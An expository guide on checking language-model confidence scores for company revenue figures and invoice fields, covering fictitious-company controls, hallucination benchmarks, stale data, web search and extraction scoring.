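Questions about fictitious companies are the easiest of these control questions to produce in quantity. Bang and colleagues had language models generate businesses of a given type in a given city, such as a bookstore in Hong Kong named Storyhouse. Models often identify names they generated themselves as fictitious, so two models proposed names and a third combined them. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, recombined parts of existing names to produce fictitious events such as the "Battle for Wagner". *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a third method, in which a program learns which letters tend to follow which in real names and generates new names with the same pattern.

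For the revenue table, the analyst could keep the endings of real names ("Valves", "Foods") and generate new first words to make names such as "Brinmoor Gaskets". The fictitious companies should have the same mix of industries and countries as the real ones, but their names shouldn't include a distinctive word from a real company's name. A model given "Quillmark Valves" may treat it as a typing error and return the revenue of Quillmark Foods, a recalled value for the wrong company.

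Asking for a real company's revenue in a year before it was founded, or in a future year, tests whether a familiar name is enough to make the model give a figure, as the known-entity mechanism would suggest. If Quillmark was founded in 1988, it had no revenue in 1975. The analyst should check that no predecessor company published accounts for 1975, and decide beforehand how to score an answer of "$0", which is arguably correct. For a future year, the model may give a forecast, so the question should ask for reported revenue.

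The closest match to Ferrow Valves is a real private company that has never published its revenue. Such cases are also the hardest to verify, because business directories sometimes print revenue estimates for these companies, and a model that repeats an estimate is recalling a figure, not inventing one. The company also has a true revenue, so an invented figure could be right by luck, and nobody outside the company could tell.

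### Making sure that no answer exists

A plausible name may already belong to someone. Jung and Gonen searched for each candidate name in Dolma, a public collection of training text with more than 2.3 trillion tokens, and discarded any they found. They acknowledge that a name missing from Dolma may still exist, particularly if it is newer than 2023, and suggest web searches for smaller sets. For 40 companies, the analyst can search the web for each name in quotation marks and look it up in the company registers of the relevant countries.

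*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of how to transfer beliefs between versions of a model, also used web searches to check its invented entities, including a company called Delvary Systems. It then dropped any entity that the unmodified model wrongly judged to be real or unreal. An analyst testing confidence scores should not copy this second step, because it removes the names that fool the model.

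Published control questions can end up in training text, so Bang and colleagues generate new names for each evaluation. An analyst can instead keep the questions private.

The fictitious rows should go into the same table as the real ones, in random order and with the same prompt and settings. The most important setting to match is web search. Jung and Gonen noticed that chat services with search often decline to describe a fictitious concept, probably because the search finds nothing. A test with search off would therefore be a poor guide to a table the model filled with search on.

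The wording of the question matters too. Jung and Gonen asked six open models with up to 12 billion parameters about more than 60,000 invented terms and names. The models treated them as real in 16% of responses when asked whether they existed, and in 33% when asked what they meant. The gap was much wider for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b at its medium reasoning setting. It accepted 4% of invented events, places and works when asked whether they existed, but 68% when asked where they were or took place. A request for a company's latest revenue presupposes that the company exists, so asking "Is Brinmoor Gaskets a real company?" would be too easy a test.

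For each control row, the analyst should record whether the model returned a figure, the figure itself, its score and any comment. The analyst should read the comment even when the revenue field is empty, because a model can decline to answer and still make false claims about related subjects. Jung and Gonen found such claims in 17% of the 64 responses they examined in which models had declined to answer.

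### Forty fictitious companies

Suppose the analyst adds 40 fictitious companies. The model returns no figure for 18 of them, a figure with a score of 0.95 for 15, and a figure with a lower score for seven. The table compares all 40 with the 200 real rows from the checked sample.

| Response | Real companies | Fictitious companies | Real share / fictitious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure scored 0.95 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 1.6 |
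| Figure with a lower score | 80 of 200 (40%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 2.3 |
| No figure | 0 of 200 (0%) | 18 of 40 (45%) | 0 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a response multiplies the odds that a company is real. Across all 240 rows, the odds are 200 to 40, or 5 to 1. Among the rows scored 0.95, they are 120 to 15, or 8 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1.6. If half the companies in a list were real, a score of 0.95 would raise the probability that a company is real from 50% to only 62%. If the model had given 0.95 to just one of the 40 fictitious companies, the ratio would have been 24.

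In this sample, a score below 0.95 is stronger evidence that a company is real than a score of 0.95 is. All of the useful information comes from whether the model returned a figure. It returned one for every real company but for only 55% of the fictitious ones, so the presence of a figure multiplies the odds that the company is real by 1 / 0.55 = 1.8. Among the 22 figures it invented for fictitious companies, 68% had a score of 0.95, compared with 60% of the figures for real companies. When there is a figure, a score of 0.95 therefore multiplies the odds by 0.60 / 0.68 = 0.88, which lowers them slightly. With only 22 invented figures, this reversal could be due to chance, but the sample gives no sign that the score helps.

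The ratio of 1.6 is imprecise, with a 95% range of about 1.1 to 2.4. Even if none of the 40 fictitious companies had received 0.95, the true share that would receive it could be as high as 7%. Once the analyst has checked the names, there is nothing to look up for fictitious rows, so using 100 or 200 takes little extra work.

These rows should stay out of the calibration figures, because including them would make the result depend on how many fictitious companies the analyst chose to add. Adding the 15 invented values to the group scored 0.95 would lower its accuracy from 70% to 62%. With 400 fictitious companies and the same rates, it would fall to 31%.

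### When a fictitious name is too easy

The model left the rows for 45% of the fictitious companies empty but filled in every row for the real ones, even though at least 40 of those real rows contained invented values. It evidently handled unknown real companies differently from fictitious ones. Brinmoor was easier to decline than Ferrow because its name appeared nowhere, while Ferrow's appeared in supplier directories. For companies like Ferrow, the 37.5% figure probably understates how often the model gives an invented value a confidence of 0.95.

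Jung and Gonen tested whether fictitious names can stand in for rare ones. They compared how often eight models declined questions about invented concepts, rare real ones (at most 15 mentions in Dolma) and common ones (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, the rate for invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with the rate for rare ones, but at only 0.322 with the rate for common ones. Fictitious names are therefore useful for comparing models or prompts, but the correlation doesn't show that the rates are equal, because it would be perfect even if every model declined questions about rare names exactly half as often as questions about invented ones.

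The models that declined invented concepts most often also tended to decline more of the common real ones. This is a good reason to count empty fields among the real companies too, since a model that leaves 45% of both groups empty does not separate real companies from invented ones.

Models also reject some types of invented name more often than others. Bang and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024 on two sets of invented names, one of species and medicines and the other of businesses, events and products. All 13 accepted the species and medicines more often. GPT-4o treated 66% of them as real, compared with 19% of the businesses, events and products. The researchers created the two sets by different methods, so the type of name may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, if invented businesses are among the easier names to reject, a good result on them is only weak reassurance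 about Ferrow.

Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, vary how realistic the names are. Their test, hosted by the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany, has 200 made-up bacterial species in four sets of 50:

- two English words, such as "Blue Apple"
- two Latin words, such as "Corpus magnum"
- a real genus with an invented species, such as "Escherichia phantasmus"
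- an invented genus with a real species, such as "Pseudobacterium coli"

Münch and colleagues checked that none of the names was in the standard databases of microbes, then asked 57 models to rate their own knowledge of each species as limited, intermediate or extensive. Two of the three prompts also allowed "NA" for no knowledge, and one of these explained what each level meant. The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of their responses, and the weakest did so in about 65%. When the researchers also counted "limited" as a partial hallucination, the range was 0.5% to 92%.

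The prompts partly explain this wider range. One of them has no "NA" option, so "limited" is the most cautious label available. A model that chose "limited" there and "NA" everywhere else would have a rate of 33%. The missing option also affects the ranking, which awards three points for "NA" or a refusal, two for "limited", one for "intermediate" and none for "extensive".

The test also covers only how models describe their knowledge. The results from gpt-oss-20b show that a model can correctly say something doesn't exist and still supply details about it when a question assumes it exists.

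In a second test, Münch and colleagues take thousands of real species and compare the level of knowledge a model claims for each with the number of Google results for its name. An analyst could do the same with the real companies in the table. If companies with few search results receive 0.95 as often as well-known ones, the score does not reflect how much the model could have learned about them. This check needs no fictitious names, but search counts are only a rough guide to what was in the training data.

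### Confidence on invented and unknowable questions

Most tests with invented names record whether a model answers, without asking for a confidence score. Mason and Anand (2026) asked for one in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*. Their questions covered well-known facts, true but unlikely facts, plausible inventions such as a made-up medical syndrome, obvious inventions, and things nobody could know, such as what is in the next room. In four families of open models, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, so wrong answers mostly had higher scores than correct ones. Confidence was highest for the plausible inventions.

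The models were less certain about the unknowable questions. A control set of only such questions would not have revealed the problem, which is another reason to use companies that look ordinary. But the finding that stated confidence can be inverted on invented subjects comes from a preprint on open models, and it conflicts with the AUROC above 0.9 that Meyer and colleagues measured for two more capable models on trivia. It doesn't establish that confidence is usually inverted on such subjects.

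Mason and Anand also prove that text alone cannot guarantee honesty. Their proof compares two worlds. In one, a researcher published a study in 2021, and in the other, neither the researcher nor the study exists. A model that receives only a question about the study must respond with the same probabilities in both. If honesty requires it to answer correctly at least 90% of the time in the first world and to decline at least 90% of the time in the second, the two probabilities must add up to at least 1.8, which is impossible because they cannot total more than 1. The proof is sound, but a score can still be useful because the analyst's model works in only one world, and its training text mentioned some companies and not others.

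ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test of 15 leading models, also includes unknowable questions. Its 200 private multiple-choice questions consist of 50 each on spatial reasoning, calculation, finding a particular word in a well-known text, and facts nobody could work out without having been there. One example of the last kind is the colour of a kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model answered all 200 questions three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100% with each answer. The results below cover all four categories. A random guesser who always states 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875.

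| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
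| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

The human tester, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 92% of the spatial questions right, 88% of the calculations, 56% of the word lookups and 28% of the unknowable questions. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the calculations. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the random guesser in every category and was most overconfident on the spatial and word questions.

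The models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They usually stated 25% but were right far more often than that. Even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident here. This looks like the opposite of Mason and Anand's result, but the format of the questions may explain the difference. With four options, a model can make an informed guess, because some colours are more likely than others for a kiosk. The prompt also tells the model that 25 means random guessing, which gives it a suitable number to state when it doesn't know. A revenue field has no options and no such hint, so models may not give such low scores there.

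### AA-Omniscience

Another way to avoid names that are too easy is to use real facts that are too obscure for most models. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does this in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including business, law and health. The model has no documents or search tools and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. A second model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, a reply of "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

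Like Shah and colleagues, Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, though they also include partially correct answers in that total. A low rate means that a model usually declines when it lacks the answer. The rate doesn't measure how likely a given answer is to be right, as two results from the first version show. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others, ignoring partially correct answers.

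| First version, 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | GPT-5 (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all questions | 16% | 39% |
| Hallucination rate | 26% | 81% |
| Incorrect, of all questions | 22% | 49% |
| Correct among correct and incorrect answers | 42% | 44% |

GPT-5's hallucination rate is three times as high, but both models are right slightly less than half the time when they give a definite answer. The benchmark measures abstention and doesn't collect confidence scores, so it can't show whether a model would have given its wrong answers a confidence of 0.95.

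As of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Argon as having the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Carbon has the highest net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, at 54. Together with its hallucination rate, this implies that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and between 4% and 5% incorrectly. Argon is not among the top three by net score, and the third-highest score is 46, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate is low because it often declines to answer, so an analyst who used it would have more empty fields to fill by hand than with Carbon.

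Results from the two versions are not comparable. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on version 1.1 without having become worse.

Second-hand reports of these figures also need checking. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives Carbon a rate that Artificial Analysis's page lists for Argon. Voss probably confused the two models. Artificial Analysis updates the page as new models appear, so anyone choosing a model should consult the current version.

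## Company figures answered from memory

When the analyst supplies only a company's name and web search is off, the model has nothing to copy, so any revenue it gives is either recalled or invented. The same is true of headcount, founding year and contact details, but some of these are easier to guess than others. A phone number follows no pattern, so an invented one is almost always wrong. An invented email address that combines "info@" with the company's web domain will often work. A founding year never changes, although a merged company may have several defensible ones. Headcount figures go out of date quickly and depend on whether the company counts part-time and agency staff. A score of 0.95 can therefore be about right in one column and far too high in the next, so each column needs its own sample of checked answers.

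### Revenue from memory

Shah and colleagues tested language models on 197,011 questions about the revenue of 17,621 companies listed on US stock exchanges between 1980 and 2022. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true figure. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 answered every question, while three more expensive models answered a sample of 8,600.

The models did far better on recent years than on early ones. Llama-3-70B gave a correct revenue for 54.17% of companies in 2017 but only 6.32% in 1995, although the US financial regulator has put company accounts online since 1995. The same trend appeared among 430 companies that were listed in all 43 years, so changes in which companies were listed don't explain it. Accuracy dipped again for 2021 and 2022, and Shah and colleagues do not establish why.

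These results would be worse under the analyst's 1% rule. With a 10% tolerance, a model that gives the previous year's revenue is counted as correct whenever revenue has changed by less than about 10%.

Company size also mattered. Shah and colleagues measured it by market value, the total price of a company's shares, and expressed its effect in odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). For Llama-3-70B, a tenfold larger market value multiplied the odds of a correct figure by about 2.7 and the odds of a wrong figure by about 1.2. For GPT-4o, the factors were about 2.5 and 1.1.

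Both can rise together because a model can also give no figure. The percentages below are hypothetical values for a small company. Multiplying them by the factors of 2.7 and 1.2 gives the values for a company ten times as large.

| Outcome | Small company | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct figure | 10% | 23% |
| Wrong figure | 30% | 34% |
| No figure | 60% | 43% |
| Correct among figures given | 25% | 40% |
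| Hallucination rate | 33% | 44% |

The hallucination rate in the last row is again the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong figure. It rises from 30/90 for the small company to 34/77 for the larger one, even though a figure for the larger company is more likely to be right. An analyst who read the rate as the share of the model's figures that are wrong would mistakenly trust the small company's figure more.

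This pattern would appear if a familiar name made the model less likely to decline to answer. Shah and colleagues suggest that the models are more confident about large companies and recent years, but they collected no confidence scores, so their data can't confirm this. They ran the test in February 2025 on models released in 2024 and early 2025.

### A newer test that asks what the model knows

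Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, come closer to measuring confidence in company figures. They collected 2,226 dated facts about the US economy. Of these, 540 are month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the rest are statistics such as inflation and interest rates. In one question, the model has to choose the right value from a short list. Another lists every value twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing.

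GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of the facts that simple strategies, such as repeating the previous month's value, would get wrong. Random choice would score about 27%. But GPT-5 reported knowing only 38% of the full set, and it chose the right value for about 61% of the facts it reported not knowing.

This is underconfidence, whereas a 0.95 beside Ferrow's invented revenue is overconfidence. The list of options may explain some of the difference, because a model can recognise a value it would not have produced unaided. The underconfident answers in ConfidenceBench also came from multiple-choice questions. A claim to know or not to know is also much coarser than a score from 0 to 1, and company prices make up only a quarter of the facts. The result is a good reason not to assume that models always overstate what they know, but it doesn't give a calibration figure that an analyst could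 apply to a column of revenues.

The analyst has to measure that figure on the table itself, and even a carefully measured one has limits.

### Listed companies as a stand-in for private ones

Models know most about the companies whose revenue is easiest to check. In *Profit Mirage* (2025), leading models scored 85% on questions about past share prices, such as Nvidia's closing price on a particular day. Answers within 1% of the correct price earned full marks, and those within 3% earned half. Nobody would expect models to recall a private valve maker's revenue as accurately.

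Suppose that the 120 checked rows with a score of 0.95, of which 84 were correct, had all been listed companies. The analyst replaces 0.95 with the observed 0.70 and applies the new score to 300 private companies that also received 0.95. If only 30% of the private figures are correct, the result is:

| 300 private companies | Expected at 0.70 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 210 | 90 |
| Wrong | 90 | 210 |

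The correction reduced the overconfidence from 65 points to 40. But the corrected confidence scores still have a Brier score of 0.37 on these rows, which is worse than the 0.25 from writing 0.50 in every row.

The score can fail like this even if the model assigns it in the same way throughout. In the earlier example, recalled values with a score of 0.95 were right 97.5% of the time and invented ones 15% of the time. At those rates, an accuracy of 70% means two-thirds of the figures are recalled, and an accuracy of 30% means only 18% are. The share of recalled figures differs between listed and private companies, and the score doesn't show this difference.

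The remedy is to sample each type of company separately, and the samples can be small. If the analyst checks 40 rows for private companies with a score of 0.95 and finds 12 correct, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 18% to 45%, which rules out 70%.

In real tests, too, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can change greatly from one set of questions to another. One reasoning model in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) averaged 81% confidence on logic questions from a law school admission test but got 42% of them right. On English questions from a college admission test, it averaged 84% confidence and got 98% right. A correction learned from the logic questions would have lowered its confidence on the English questions, where it was already too low.

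### Small and foreign companies within the average

Sampling listed and private companies separately still leaves differences in accuracy within each type. Suppose the analyst checks figures for 200 listed companies, all with a score of 0.95. The figures are correct for 120 of the 150 US companies (80%) and 20 of the 50 companies listed elsewhere (40%). The overall accuracy is again 70%, but a corrected score of 0.70 is 10 points too low for Quillmark Foods and 30 points too high for its Chilean competitor.

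Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, tested six models on 2,135 companies from 15 stock market indices, including those of the United States, Japan, Chile and Ghana. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, gives a model documents found by a search.) The models answered multiple-choice questions about each company's founding year, headquarters, industry and key people. Without any supporting text, all six were more accurate for large English-speaking markets than for smaller ones. On founding years, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy ranged from about 22% in the weakest markets to about 76% in the strongest, while GPT-5's was above 90% everywhere.

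Company size explained some of this variation, but differences between markets remained when Havaldar and Santus compared companies of similar revenue rank within their own markets. An analyst should therefore sample by country as well as by size. The test measured only accuracy, but the analyst's own table will show whether models also give lower confidence scores for the companies on which they are less accurate.

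### Reference data with errors of their own

A correct answer can be marked wrong because the database lists a different figure. Suppose Quillmark's accounts report revenue of $412.6 million, excluding sales taxes, and a commercial database lists $430 million because it includes them. A model that recalls the figure from the accounts is 4% off and fails the 1% rule. Figures also commonly differ because sources assign a financial year ending in March to different calendar years, or because one source covers only the parent company and another covers the whole group. To avoid this last problem, Shah and colleagues kept only companies that report combined accounts for the parent and its subsidiaries, which excluded some foreign companies.

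Errors in the database distort high scores most. If the database is off by more than 1% in one row out of 20, a group of figures that is really 95% correct will appear about 90% correct, and a well-calibrated score of 0.95 will look overconfident. The measured accuracy of a group that is 30% correct will fall by only 1.5 points.

The opposite error is harder to notice. If the model learned a wrong revenue figure from a web page and the database copied the same page, the wrong figure passes the check. Havaldar and Santus took their reference answers from Wikipedia, which language models are commonly trained on, so their results partly measure agreement with Wikipedia. Wikipedia also lacks figures an analyst wants for many companies. Of the companies in their test, 26% had no revenue listed and 27% had no employee count.

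The analyst can define revenue in the prompt and use the same definition when checking the answers. It also helps to compare a few dozen database entries with the original accounts, including some where the model and the database agree.

### The same error in many rows

When a model lacks a figure, it may give the same number for many companies. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, asked small open models for statistics about US counties. The models reproduced the exact population of many counties, especially large ones. For less common statistics, such as the share of mortgages in arrears, their answers clustered on a few values.

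Further training on financial text can make this much worse. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, trained an open model with 7 billion parameters to summarise company reports. Certain memorised amounts, such as "USD 3.3 billion", then appeared in up to 37% to 50% of its summaries of unrelated documents. When the input contained no absolute amounts, the original model invented an amount in 0.8% of cases, while the retrained versions did so in at least 90%.

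The model might make the same mistake in several rows of the revenue table. For example, it might write $48.2 million for Ferrow and for three other valve makers, or misread the units for every Japanese company and make all of those figures a thousand times too large. The usual margin of error assumes that each row is right or wrong independently of the others. If the 120 checked rows consisted of 30 groups of four that were always right or wrong together, they would contain only as much information as 30 independent rows, and the margin would double from 8 to 16 points.

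Some real errors also appear to cluster in the same documents. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 investment memos and checked 77,272 claims in them against official filings. Depending on the agent, the filings contradicted 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, and 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one such claim. If errors were independent and every memo had the average of 54 claims, 47% to 62% of the memos would contain one. Differences in memo length could explain part of this gap.

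An analyst can look for shared errors by sorting the revenue column by value, because unrelated companies seldom have the same revenue to the nearest $100,000. The analyst should check each repeated figure and, if it is wrong in one row, check every other row that contains it. When estimating the margin of error, it is safer to sample and count whole groups, such as all valve makers, than single rows.

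### Figures that go out of date

Quillmark's $412.6 million is correct only until the company publishes its next accounts. The earlier sample contained 78 correct recalled figures with a score of 0.95. If 60 of those companies report new revenues that differ by more than 1%, accuracy at 0.95 falls from 70% (84 of 120) to 20% (24 of 120), even though neither the model nor the table has changed.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, measured how sharply recall falls for recent results. They first estimated where each model's financial knowledge ends by asking 200 multiple-choice questions about each month and finding when accuracy settled at a lower level. They then asked for the earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) of 50 large US companies, giving only the company and the quarter. The models had to answer, and an answer counted as correct if it was within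 5 cents or 10% of the actual figure, whichever was larger.

| Model | Results published before knowledge declines | Results published after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21% | 14% |

Some of the later results were harder to guess. An older model that could not have learned either set also did worse on the later one. This difference in difficulty accounts for about 9 points of Sol's 56-point decline and nearly all of Haiku's. Sol scored 31% on results beyond its boundary, probably because some companies' earnings changed little and the tolerance was generous.

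In the test by Qian and colleagues, the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance for facts dated after mid-2021, but its responses still claimed knowledge of facts up to early 2023. The developer's stated cutoff for the training data was later still, December 2023. An analyst therefore can't rely on the confidence column or the published cutoff to show when the model's accuracy drops.

Asking for revenue in a named financial year is better than asking for the "latest" revenue, because a correct figure for 2024 stays correct unless the company restates it. The analyst should also date each checked sample and repeat the check after companies publish their annual results.

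### A different model under the same name

A provider may update a model or redirect requests to a cheaper one without changing the name the analyst uses. Li and colleagues found that Sol was right 87% of the time on the older quarters, while Luna, a model of the same generation, was right 52% of the time. If the analyst calibrated the scores on rows from a model like Sol and a model like Luna filled the next 500 rows, the second batch could look the same but contain far more errors.

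The analyst should request a dated version of the model where the service allows it, as Shah and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and store the version name with every row. As a further check, the analyst can include a fixed set of 50 companies with known revenues in each new batch and compare the figures and scores with those from the previous run. The set should include private companies, because a weaker model might still give the correct revenue for the largest listed companies.

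### Revenues that nobody outside the company can check

If Ferrow Valves publishes no accounts, the analyst can't find out whether its revenue is really $48.2 million. Some company registers have a balance sheet for such companies but no revenue figure. If a business directory lists the same revenue, that may only mean that two estimates match.

The 30% accuracy measured for private companies therefore applies only to those with published accounts, because the analyst couldn't check the others. Suppose the analyst drew 100 private rows with a score of 0.95, could check 40, and found 12 correct. Accuracy over all 100 could be anywhere from 12%, if all 60 unchecked figures are wrong, to 72%, if they are all right. As in the earlier sample with missing accounts, the true value is probably near the lower end, but checking more companies that publish accounts wouldn't narrow the range.

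The analyst can ask some of the companies directly, which also works for headcount and contact details. Where that isn't practical, the row should be labeled something like "unverified estimate" instead of given a corrected score, because there are no observed outcomes to calculate one from. A broad revenue band may be more useful than a precise figure. For a valve maker with 200 employees, $20 million to $100 million is a reasonable guess, and it doesn't imply that anyone has seen the accounts.

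### When the model can search the web

With search, a model can find and copy a figure instead of recalling it. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), a small Mistral model gave current share prices for ten companies from memory with an average error of 210%, and none was within 5% of the actual price. It put Tesla at $1 when the price was $407.43. When each question included a live quote, all ten answers were correct. Search results rarely supply just the figure needed, so the model has to pick the right page, year and line.

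Havaldar and Santus tested the effect of wrong text by taking a description of another company and inserting the name of the one in the question. With this text, GPT-5 got wrong 59% to 68% of the founding years it had answered correctly from memory, depending on the market. When the description kept the other company's own name, it got at most 2% of them wrong. The test is artificial, and the prompt invited the models to use the text if it was helpful. Still, a web page that mixes up details of Ferrow Valves and a similarly named company would create much the same problem. Correct descriptions raised accuracy but did not remove the differences between markets.

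Calibration measured with search off does not apply to a table made with search on. For example, search might raise accuracy from 70% to 95% for listed companies, whose accounts are easy to find, but only from 30% to 35% for private companies, for which the model finds a directory estimate or nothing. Average accuracy would rise, but the gap between the two types would grow from 40 to 60 points.

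The analyst should therefore draw a new sample with search on and keep the split by company type. The analyst should also record whether the model searched for each row, because it may answer some questions from memory even when search is available. For rows with a source, the model can return the page address, the financial year and the sentence that contains the figure. A person can then check in a minute whether the page exists, concerns the right company and shows that revenue. Rows without a source remain answers from memory, and the analyst should calibrate them separately.

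## Fields extracted from invoices and reports

When the analyst attaches a document, the right value should be somewhere in it. Nobody could look up a source for Ferrow's $48.2 million, but Ostrand's $7.9 million came from an annual report, which a person or program can search. A confidence score for an extracted value can therefore use evidence from outside the model, such as whether and where the value appears in the document and how legible that part of the scan is.

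### An invoice without a VAT number

Suppose the analyst also has to record supplier invoices in a form with five fields. Ostrand Pumps sends an invoice but forgets to print its VAT number, the number that identifies a business for sales tax. The model returns:

| Field | Printed on the invoice | Model's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Ostrand Pumps | Ostrand Pumps | 0.95 |
| Invoice number | 20417 | 20417 | 0.95 |
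| Invoice date | 14 March 2026 | 14 March 2026 | 0.95 |
| Total including VAT | €1,920.00 | €1,920.00 | 0.95 |
| VAT number | nothing | 413 8827 05 | 0.95 |

The form itself may have caused the error. Many services have a mode that forces the model's output to fit a form, usually by ruling out every token that would break the form's rules and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.70 to "null" (an empty field), 0.27 to "413" and 0.03 to other numbers. If the form requires a number, the software removes "null", and the probability of "413" rises to 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.90. An analyst who receives only the rescaled probability can't tell that "null" was originally more likely than "413".

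The remaining digits can also have high probabilities. If many sample invoices in the training text contained the same placeholder number, the model might write it almost every time the form requires one. Token probability and agreement between repeated answers would then both be high, but searching the invoice for "413 8827 05" would find nothing.

Letting the model leave a field empty doesn't always stop it from inventing a value. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) describes an insurance claim by a shopkeeper whose customer slipped on a wet floor. GPT-4.1-mini had instructions to return null for missing information. The claim mentioned no insured object, yet the model created one with the identifier "OBJ-000001".

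It may help to check separately whether the document contains the answer. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) had three models judge whether each of 1,124 numbers in annual reports could be worked out from the surrounding text and tables, a question financial experts had already answered. All three models answered no for 627 numbers, and the experts agreed on 626 of them. All three answered yes for 287, and the experts agreed on 276. The models' answers differed on the other 210, so a person would still have to check nearly a fifth of the numbers.

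Invented values like the VAT number may be uncommon when a capable model reads ordinary documents. *VERDICT* (P M, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) extracted thousands of fields with Gemini 3 Flash and found invented values too rare to study. This result doesn't cover forms where no field may be left empty.

### Reading the same page in two ways

Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tests a system called ExtractConf that scores each extracted value using evidence from the page. Kumar works at Perfios, a software company. GPT-4o extracted fields from DocILE, a public collection of business invoices, and got 73% of the 267 test fields right. The scores ranked correct fields above wrong ones as follows:

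| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Token probability | 0.705 |
| Agreement across five samples | 0.744 |
| ExtractConf | 0.928 |

ExtractConf has the model read each document twice. One request, which Kumar calls Hunter, names the fields and asks for a value for each. The other, Mapper, asks the model to scan the whole page and list the values it finds for the target fields. Because Hunter pushes the model to complete a form, the model tends to produce values for fields missing from the document. Mapper avoids that pressure, but the model then tends to overlook fields that are hard to see.

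On Ostrand's invoice, Hunter would return "413 8827 05", while Mapper would probably list the other four fields and no VAT number. Repeating the Hunter request wouldn't reveal this difference, because every run would have the same VAT number field to fill.

When Mapper lists no value for a field, the value is more likely to be missing from the document, but it may still be there. Suppose 20 of 100 invoices have no VAT number and Hunter returns one for all 100. If Mapper lists no number for those 20 and also misses 8 of the 80 printed numbers, it lists none for 28 invoices. The number is missing from 20 of those 28, or 71%, compared with 20% of all invoices.

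Kumar combines the two readings with measurements of the page. Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts the image to text and gives each word a confidence score. ExtractConf checks whether the extracted value appears in that text, how sharp the image is around it, and how far apart the two readings placed the field. A classifier trained on 1,072 checked fields combines 40 such measurements into one score.

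The training probably accounts for much of the improvement. A classifier trained only on detailed token-probability statistics and field type had an AUROC of 0.880, compared with 0.705 for a plain average of token probabilities. One trained on OCR evidence and field type reached 0.896. Using every input except Mapper gave 0.911, and adding Mapper gave 0.928. Because the test had only 71 wrong fields, each of these AUROCs has a margin of error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04. The order of the trained classifiers could therefore be due to chance, but their advantage over the three untrained scores is too large to be explained that way.

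### An accuracy that the test data rule out

Kumar also reports 99.1% accuracy for the 80% of fields with the highest scores. This can't be right, and readers can check it using the numbers in the paper.

Of the 267 test fields, 196 were correct and 71 were wrong. Even a confidence score that ranked every correct field above every wrong one would leave 18 wrong fields in the top 80% (about 214 fields). The highest possible accuracy for that 80% is therefore 196 / 214, or about 92%.

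In general, if a system accepts a larger share of answers than the share that is correct, then

highest possible accuracy = share correct / share accepted.

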